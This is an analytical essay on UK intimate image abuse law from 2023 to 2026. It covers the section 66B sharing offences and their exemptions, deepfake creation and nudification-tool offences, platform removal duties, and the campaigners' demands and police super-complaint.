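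Body parts count as "exposed" even if they are covered only by underwear or visible through wet or transparent clothing. They also count if they are hidden behind a hand, an object or a digital alteration that covers no more than underwear would, so nobody can avoid the offence by putting an emoji over a woman's breasts. The definition excludes things ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding, which is still covered.

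Welsh, in *Changing the Law on Intimate Image Abuse* (2023), tests the Act's definition of an intimate image against cases of domestic abuse. The Act now covers a photograph of a woman whose partner coerced her into posing in her underwear, which probably fell outside the 2015 offence. It does not cover a photograph of her in the dress she was wearing when he raped her, even if he circulates it as a trophy and both of them know what it means. Welsh accepts that a wholly subjective definition would be unworkable. The Act's objective definition also excludes a photograph of a Muslim woman without her hijab.

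### The exemptions in section 66C

Two exemptions apply to all three sharing offences. One covers images taken in a place open to the public, where the person was voluntarily in an intimate state and had no reasonable expectation of privacy from being photographed. A news picture of naked protesters is one example. The other covers images previously shared in public with the person's consent. A defendant can rely on either exemption if they reasonably but mistakenly believed that some of these points were true. Unlike section 66B, which requires defendants to prove a reasonable excuse, section 66C does not expressly require them to prove that an exemption applies.

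The exemptions for images taken in public and for images already published with consent do not protect someone who nudifies a woman's beach photograph from a public Instagram account and shares the result. She was not voluntarily in the state that the altered picture shows, and she consented only to the publication of the original.

Performers who sell explicit material have weaker protection. The public-place exemption, which Mainwaring links to platforms like OnlyFans, depends on where the picture was taken, and most such material is made in private rooms. The exemption for previous public sharing is more likely to matter, but it does not specify whether a site open only to paying subscribers counts as public. The public-place exemption expressly includes places that charge for entry, so a performer could argue that Parliament would have used the same words here if it had meant to include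 paywalls. A defendant could argue that material anyone can pay to see is public.

Parliament also dropped the Law Commission's safeguard, set out in *Sexting*, for people who later withdraw consent to an image being public. If a woman leaves the industry, deletes her account and tells a former customer to stop reposting her old pictures, she may therefore have no remedy under section 66B if he continues. Threatening to share an image is not an offence under section 66B(4) if an exemption would cover the sharing, so he could also threaten to send the pictures to her new employer without committing that offence. Blackmail or harassment law might still apply.

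This matters for #NotYourPorn because Elena Michael had said that its recommendations took account of sex workers. Section 66B would help someone in Madison Elliott's position, whose webcam session was private, more than someone who published intimate images openly and later changed her mind.

The remaining two exemptions concern children and apply only to the base offence. One allows sharing connected with the medical care of a child under 16 who cannot consent. The other allows sharing the kind of picture that families and friends ordinarily share.

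### Whether a platform can commit the offence

A person shares an image by giving or showing it to someone else, or making it available to them, by any means. Showing someone the image on a phone in a pub counts, as does pinning a print to a noticeboard. Sending the image to the woman in it also counts, which the 2015 offence did not cover. Welsh gives the example of a former partner who sends such an image with the caption "you will always be mine".

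Under section 66D(3), the provider of an internet service "by means of which" someone shares an image does not count as a person who shares it. A pornography site therefore does not commit the sharing offence when a user uploads a stolen video, even if the site earns money from the video.

Section 66D(3) may protect a provider even when it does more than provide its service. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a provider does not commit the Act's false communications offence "simply by virtue of" providing its service, which suggests that it could be liable for doing something more. Section 66D(3) has no such qualification, so if a site's own employee uploaded a video, the employee could be guilty, but the company could argue that it was not. The Act also makes company officers liable in some circumstances for several other communications offences that their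 companies commit, but not for the sharing offence.

Prosecutors might try to use the ordinary rules on assisting another person's crime against a site that knowingly helped an uploader. They would have to prove what the people running the site knew, which is difficult when it carries millions of videos. Section 66B therefore offers very little for the campaign's original purpose. Any pressure on hosts has to come from regulation, including the 48-hour removal requirement that Hanson (2026) described as a Home Office minister in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*.

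### Four cases under the old offence and the new

Suppose a man posts a nude photograph of a female friend to his football team's group chat because he thinks it is funny. Under the 2015 offence he would not have been guilty, since he did not intend to distress her. He now commits the base offence unless he reasonably believed she had agreed or can prove a reasonable excuse, and meaning it as a joke satisfies neither condition. If he meant the joke to humiliate her, prosecutors could charge the more serious offence, with the base offence as an alternative.

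Someone put the campaigner Kate Isaacs's face on a performer's body and posted the deepfake video under her name. The 2015 offence did not cover altered images, whatever the poster's intention. Under section 66B(2), a person who posts such a video to humiliate someone can be imprisoned for up to two years.

A man who makes a nude deepfake from a colleague's photograph and keeps it on his laptop has not disclosed it under the 2015 offence or shared it under section 66B. Between January 2024 and February 2026, neither offence applied to him unless he showed the image to someone or threatened to. A separate offence of creating such images came into force on 6 February 2026, under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

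It is unclear whether section 66B covers sending a link to an intimate image that is already online. For example, a student might find a classmate's stolen video on a public website and send the address to twenty friends. Under the 2015 offence, he could be convicted only if he meant to distress her and the court decided that sending the link amounted to disclosing the video. Section 66B does not require intent to distress, but a court would still have to decide whether he had made the video "available" to people who could already have found it.

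The Law Commission had recommended expressly excluding such "secondary sharing", but Parliament neither expressly excluded nor included it. The Act's provisions on false and threatening messages and on encouraging self-harm expressly cover hyperlinks, so the omission here counts in the student's favour. However, "by any means" is broad, and a link to an obscure page that nobody would otherwise find does make the video available in practice. He is probably not guilty if the page was easy to find. If he had sent a link to a copy in his own cloud storage, he would have shared the video.

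### What Parliament left out in 2023

The largest omission from section 188 was the taking of intimate images, which the Law Commission had treated as another way of committing the same offences as sharing them. The voyeurism and upskirting offences still governed taking, and they require particular motives. A lodger who secretly films his flatmate in the shower to win a bet does not commit voyeurism, because he is not acting for sexual gratification, but he commits the base offence if he sends the film to the friend who bet against him.

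The Act also lacked an offence of installing equipment to take intimate images. The Conservative government planned to add both offences through its Criminal Justice Bill, which fell before the 2024 general election, as an MP recalled in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Ninth sitting) Debate* (2025).

Welsh argued soon after Royal Assent that enacting only part of the scheme would "confuse and complicate" the law. The lodger's case supports this, since the same film is subject to two tests. The criticism is weaker where the victim took the picture herself or the picture is a deepfake. Those cases involve no separate taking offence to reconcile with the sharing offence, so the new law is simpler for them than the old.

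Welsh's other objection is that none of the offences includes an intention to control or coerce, although abusive partners use images to control women. The Law Commission considered adding one but decided that existing offences dealt better with such conduct. A controlling man who shares a picture still commits the base offence, and one who threatens to share it commits the threat offence, so few would avoid liability altogether. But if prosecutors cannot also prove an intention to distress or a sexual purpose, a man who shares a picture to force his partner's obedience faces six months rather than two years. Welsh also worries that police will use section 66B for a single incident and overlook the separate offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, which Welsh considers the better charge for a pattern of abuse. Adding an intention to control to section 66B could increase that risk by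 making the section more attractive to police.

Welsh also criticises the lack of any reference to sections 74 to 76 of the 2003 Act, which deal with consent. This is only partly right, because section 74 applies throughout the part of the Act that contains section 66B. It defines consent as agreement by choice, with the freedom and capacity to choose. Parliament did omit the presumptions in sections 75 and 76, under which certain facts, such as violence or some kinds of deception, count as evidence or proof that there was no consent.

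### The amendments of 2026

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, fills most of the gaps. It creates offences of taking or recording an intimate image without consent, with the same three levels as sharing, and of installing, adapting, preparing or maintaining equipment to do so. It also criminalises copying an image sent for temporary viewing, for instance by taking a screenshot of a disappearing message.

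It also amends the sharing provisions. The presumptions about deception in section 76 will apply to sharing, but those in section 75 will apply only to taking. Courts will be able to try British nationals who commit the more serious sharing and threat offences abroad. An addition to section 66D(3) provides that an internet company is not a person "with whom" someone shares an image either, so backing up a picture to a private cloud account will not count as sharing it with the company that runs the service.

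The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a longer time limit for prosecuting the base sharing offence among the reforms. This is the change most likely to affect ordinary cases. Prosecutors normally have six months to begin a case that only magistrates can try, and in the Matthews case the police investigation alone took longer than that.

These amendments do not take effect until ministers bring them into force. The law firm DWF, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), still listed intimate image abuse among the reforms to watch for in July. On 9 November, Powell reported in *MOJ circular* on a Ministry of Justice circular that announced the start of sections on child abduction and extreme pornography, but not of these amendments.

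## The gaps campaigners named and what became of them, 2023 to 2026

In September 2024, eight months after the sharing offence came into force, #NotYourPorn, the End Violence Against Women Coalition, Clare McGlynn and the magazine Glamour UK launched a joint campaign for a dedicated image-based abuse law. A survivor who uses the name Jodie led the campaign. In 2021 an anonymous email alerted her to sexual deepfakes of her on an online forum, and she eventually discovered that her best friend was responsible. According to the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2024), police told her they could charge him only over the foul language he had used online.

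The campaign made five demands:

- stronger criminal laws on creating, taking and sharing intimate images without consent
- better civil laws, so that survivors could act against perpetrators and technology companies and get content taken down
- prevention through relationships and sex education
- funding for specialist support services
- an online abuse commission to hold technology companies to account

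Elena Michael called these the minimum that survivors needed. She accepted that the Online Safety Act was a start but said it "doesn't go far enough". Jodie's case supports her only in part. Anyone who published those deepfakes in September 2024 would have committed the new sharing offence, so the police could no longer have given Jodie the same answer. But making the pictures, or asking someone else to make them, was still lawful.

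### Priority status

Earlier that month the government had announced a "crackdown on intimate image abuse", which made the section 66B offence a priority offence. Under the Online Safety Act, a platform must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risk of people using its service to commit a priority offence. It must also minimise how long such content stays up. For other illegal content, the main duty is to remove it swiftly once the platform knows about it.

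The campaigners called the change "administrative" because image-based abuse was already a priority, and the original list did include the 2015 disclosure offence. However, a platform applying that offence had to consider whether the uploader meant to cause distress, which it can rarely know. Section 66B's base offence does not require that intent, so the change had some practical value. It gave survivors nothing they could use themselves, though, because the duties concern a company's systems, and a company can comply with them and still miss a particular video.

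Ministers kept adding to the list. In April 2026 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026), that the government was also prioritising the additional image offences it had created. In September, almost three years after the Online Safety Act became law, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had weeks left to introduce safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

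### Making deepfakes

The Law Commission had advised against a creation offence, mainly because it thought most of the harm came from sharing. The Conservative government proposed one in 2024, but conviction would have depended on the maker's motive. Campaigners saw this as a loophole because someone who claimed to have made an image for fun might escape conviction, as they might have under the 2015 offence. The proposal fell when the Prime Minister called the general election.

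The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created an offence without the loophole. The new section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it a crime to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult who does not consent, without reasonably believing that they do. The image must look like a photograph or film. Altering a real nude photograph does not count if the result shows nothing intimate that was not already visible, so cropping or brightening one is not an offence.

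Section 66F covers asking for such an image, whether or not anyone makes it and wherever the person asked is. A man commits the offence when he posts a colleague's holiday photographs on a forum and asks strangers to digitally undress her, or when he accepts a stranger's offer to do so.

Only magistrates can try these two offences, and the maximum sentence is six months. That maximum is the same whether someone makes a deepfake to humiliate a woman or out of curiosity, whereas sharing it to humiliate her carries up to two years. Defendants have a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse, which the Act does not define. Ministers must publish a review of that defence within two years of the offences coming into force. Courts can also take away the image and any device that contains it.

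The offences did not start until 6 February 2026, although the Act had passed the previous summer. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the start to the controversy over Grok, X's AI tool, which people had used to produce sexualised images. On the day the offences began, Imam Mazhari of #NotYourPorn and other campaigners delivered a petition to Downing Street. McGlynn's *Image-Based Abuse Petition Delivered to 10 Downing Street* (2026) credits Baroness Charlotte Owen with leading the work in Parliament.

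### Nudification tools and secret filming

Kate Isaacs argued in 2022 that the makers of deepfake apps were culpable if they did not try to detect sexual content. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* comes close to her position. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a program or service for generating purported intimate images. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was doing this. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool on someone without that person's consent.

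The maximum sentence is three years, six times the maximum for using the tool. Company directors who consent to the offence or connive in it are also guilty. Internet providers that only carry or store a tool for a user have some protection, but a host loses that protection if it learns what the tool is and does not promptly remove it.

The offence clearly covers an app that advertises its ability to undress women. It is less clear how it applies to a general image generator that will do the same if a user words the request carefully. The developer could argue that no reasonable person would think it had supplied the product for that use. If that failed, it would have to show that its safeguards were as good as could reasonably be expected. Police had no guidance until October, more than three months after the offence came into force, when the Home Office issued *Making or supplying purported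 intimate image generators* (2026). The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but a foreign developer with no presence in Britain would be much harder to prosecute.

The offences of taking intimate images have made less progress. On 29 June ministers brought the section on taking into force only "for specified purposes", although Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave that as the date on which the whole Act would take effect. The section's status had not changed by August, so the lodger who films his flatmate for a bet still seems to commit no intimate image offence until he shares the film.

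### The committee's report and the government's reply

The House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee examined many of the remaining gaps. In May 2024, Georgia Harrison told the committee that it felt like "a kick in the teeth" that the video of her was still legal to share online after her former partner's conviction (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Several platforms had answered her removal requests with automated messages promising a reply in four to six days. She wanted them to suspend a reported video the same day and review it afterwards.

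The committee's March 2025 report recommended making it an offence to possess non-consensual intimate images, as it is with child sexual abuse material. SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) adds that the committee wanted the definition to include "culturally intimate" images, such as a picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab. Glitch's *Government VAWG Strategy* quotes the committee's call for a quick and inexpensive civil process.

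Harrison thought platforms were unsure whether they had the right to remove footage that no court had declared illegal. The committee's proposed possession offence would partly address this by making the footage itself unlawful to keep. But the Law Commission's concern that such an offence could catch a former partner with a forgotten backup still applies. A court order declaring particular footage illegal after a conviction would avoid that problem and is closer to what Harrison requested, but it would help only survivors whose cases end in a conviction.

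The government replied in May 2025. SWGfL's *UK Government Rejects Recommendations to Tackle NCII Abuse* counted 14 of the 19 recommendations as rejected or partly rejected. That total combines outright refusals with partial agreement, so it may make the reply look more negative than it was. The End Violence Against Women Coalition's *Government's refusal to act on image-based sexual abuse a devastating letdown* (2025) highlights the refusals to create the possession offence and to extend the time limits for prosecuting abuse that victims discover late. In June the Women and Equalities Committee wrote to the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones that the reply "leaves genuine need unmet". The first issue in its letter, *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), was the lack of an accessible way for victims to get content taken down or blocked.

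Within a year the government had acted on time limits and removal. According to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, prosecutors will have six months from the date they have enough evidence to prosecute the base sharing offence, up to a maximum of three years after the offence. They will still be unable to bring that charge if the victim discovers the offence after four years.

### Removal within 48 hours

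The removal duty reached its final form late in the passage of the Crime and Policing Bill. On 16 April, Baroness Levitt asked the Lords to accept a new clause in place of two of their own amendments (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The clause has been in force since 29 June.

The person in the image, or someone acting for them, reports it to the platform. The report must identify the content, give contact details and declare in good faith that the content is an illegally shared intimate image. The platform must have systems designed to remove the content and any copies it identifies as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours at most. Search engines have a matching duty to stop people from finding it through their results. The 48-hour limit is a large improvement on four to six days, though Harrison had told MPs that the first 24 hours were crucial.

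A platform need not remove content if it "considers" that the content is not an illegally shared intimate image, or that the report does not come from the person shown or their representative. The person who reported it can then use a faster complaints procedure, but the platform runs that too. The duty also depends on section 66B, so it does not help a performer whose old pictures fall within one of that section's exemptions.

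If Ofcom finds that a company has broken these rules in how it handles stolen videos and orders it to fix the breach, the company now commits a crime if it ignores the order without a reasonable excuse. Section 66B still does not apply to the site itself, but this is the closest the law has come to #NotYourPorn's original aim of making it illegal to host such material.

Two further measures are meant to stop images from reappearing. Ministers must designate a registry, possibly the Revenge Porn Helpline, to give internet companies information about known images. They may later require companies to share hashes, digital fingerprints that let a system recognise copies of an image. Courts will be able to order convicted offenders to delete images or remove them from the internet. This power had not come into force by August 2026, and it will not cover offences committed before it does.

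### Civil remedies, the definition and a commission

The campaign has made much less progress on its other legal demands. McGlynn's account of the February 2026 petition still listed demands for a broader definition of intimate images, an independent Online Safety Commission and civil routes that do not depend on a criminal case.

A survivor could decide for herself whether to bring a civil claim, and would ordinarily have to prove it only on the balance of probabilities. But she would need to know whom to sue and be able to afford it, which is presumably why the committee wanted the process to be cheap. Glitch proposes a government-funded redress scheme outside the criminal law, which could help people whose abuser is anonymous or has no money.

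In 2024, Parliament came close to debating whether the definition of an intimate image should take account of religious dress. Changing Lives' *Tackling intimate image abuse through policy and practice* says the charity worked with the Labour MP Jess Phillips on an amendment to the Criminal Justice Bill, covering images of people without the hijab or niqab they normally wear. The Bill fell at the election. Phillips then became a Home Office minister, but the government's summary of the 2026 Act includes no such change. The summary does include a power to issue guidance on so-called honour-based abuse, a subject the Law Commission had asked the government to consider.

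The 2026 Act also makes it an offence to share a semen-defaced image of someone without their consent. The original picture could be an ordinary portrait, so Parliament has accepted that an image can be sexually abusive even if the person in it is fully dressed. This offence is easier to define than one on religious dress, because a court can see the defacement without knowing the person's beliefs.

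The government has not set up a commission. One that only supervised platforms would largely duplicate Ofcom. The better argument for a commission is that Ofcom oversees companies' systems and does not decide individual complaints, so if a platform refuses a woman's removal request, no independent regulator can overrule the refusal.

### The police super-complaint of October 2026

The End Violence Against Women Coalition made enforcement the first demand in *Survivors and campaigners welcome new deepfake law*, issued when the creation offence began. On 7 October 2026, #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a police super-complaint about enforcement. A super-complaint is a formal complaint by a designated body that a feature of policing is harming the public. #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint* draws on testimony from over 100 survivors, police data,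 academic research and evidence from organisations that support survivors.

| Evidence | Main findings |
|---|---|
| Data from 39 police forces, 2025 | A charging rate of 4.5%, and below 1% in some forces |
| Home Office data, 2025/26 | 569 charges |
| Short survey of survivors | 44% did not report to police. Of those who did, 65% described problems with evidence gathering, 15% said police took steps to remove images, and 48% would not report again |
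| 23 detailed case studies | Almost 80% reported problems with evidence gathering and over 60% excessive delays. None received appropriate referrals to support |

The survey's results describe only the people who answered it, because survivors who come forward to a campaign are not a random sample. Those with bad experiences of the police may be more willing to take part. Harrison, by contrast, told MPs that the police had treated her very well. In the case studies, "almost 80%" means about 18 people. Their accounts are still good evidence of what can go wrong. Some had to ask friends or relatives to download and screenshot the images because police had not done it.

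#NotYourPorn sets the 569 charges beside almost 25,000 reports to the Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025. Dividing one by the other gives about 2%, but this is not a charging rate. A helpline report is not a recorded crime, and many people who contact a helpline want an image removed and never go to the police. The figures also cover different twelve-month periods. NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*, from the National Police Chiefs' Council, gives the helpline's caseload as 521 in 2015 and 22,264 in 2024. Some of that growth may reflect greater awareness of the helpline.

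The data from the 39 forces are more informative. Campaigners had blamed the low number of convictions under the 2015 offence on the need to prove intent to cause distress. In 2025, under the new law, the charging rate was 4.5%. Charges and convictions are different measures, but this rate suggests that the intent requirement was not the only serious obstacle, and perhaps not the main one.

Charging rates have fallen in some forces since the new offences began. Refuge also found, from separate police data, that reports were rising while charging rates declined. A broader offence brings in more reports, including some that are harder to prove, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the police are doing worse. But a broader offence does not easily explain why several forces reported only one charge under section 66B in the whole year.

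The super-complaint asks police for consistent national guidance, easier reporting, faster and more competent investigations, better protection for survivors and better communication with them. It also asks them to help raise charging rates, though this is a flawed target because a force could improve its rate by recording fewer complaints.

The police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the Independent Office for Police Conduct jointly decide whether super-complaints are eligible and investigate those that are. They accepted an earlier one from the Centre for Women's Justice (*Police super complaints length of investigations into sexual offences*, 2026). They do not appear to have announced a decision on the October complaint by early December, and ministers and police chiefs do not appear to have replied publicly. The police chiefs' online reporting service, which predates the complaint,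 already makes reporting somewhat easier.

### The call for evidence of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the government opened an eight-week call for evidence on online image abuse that existing laws may not fully cover. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), the images may be real, altered or synthetic, and need not be intimate. Its examples include reposting a woman's ordinary social media photograph with degrading comments, and using smart-glasses footage to shame or harass someone. Janaya Walker of the End Violence Against Women Coalition welcomed the call but wanted it to consider civil redress and stronger regulation as well as criminal law.

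This description would cover a photograph of a Muslim woman without her hijab, posted to humiliate her, but also a good deal of ordinary online mockery. The ministry has not proposed an offence, and one would be difficult to draft. When the picture itself is innocuous, the wrong lies in how and why somebody used it, so prosecutors would probably have to prove a motive again.
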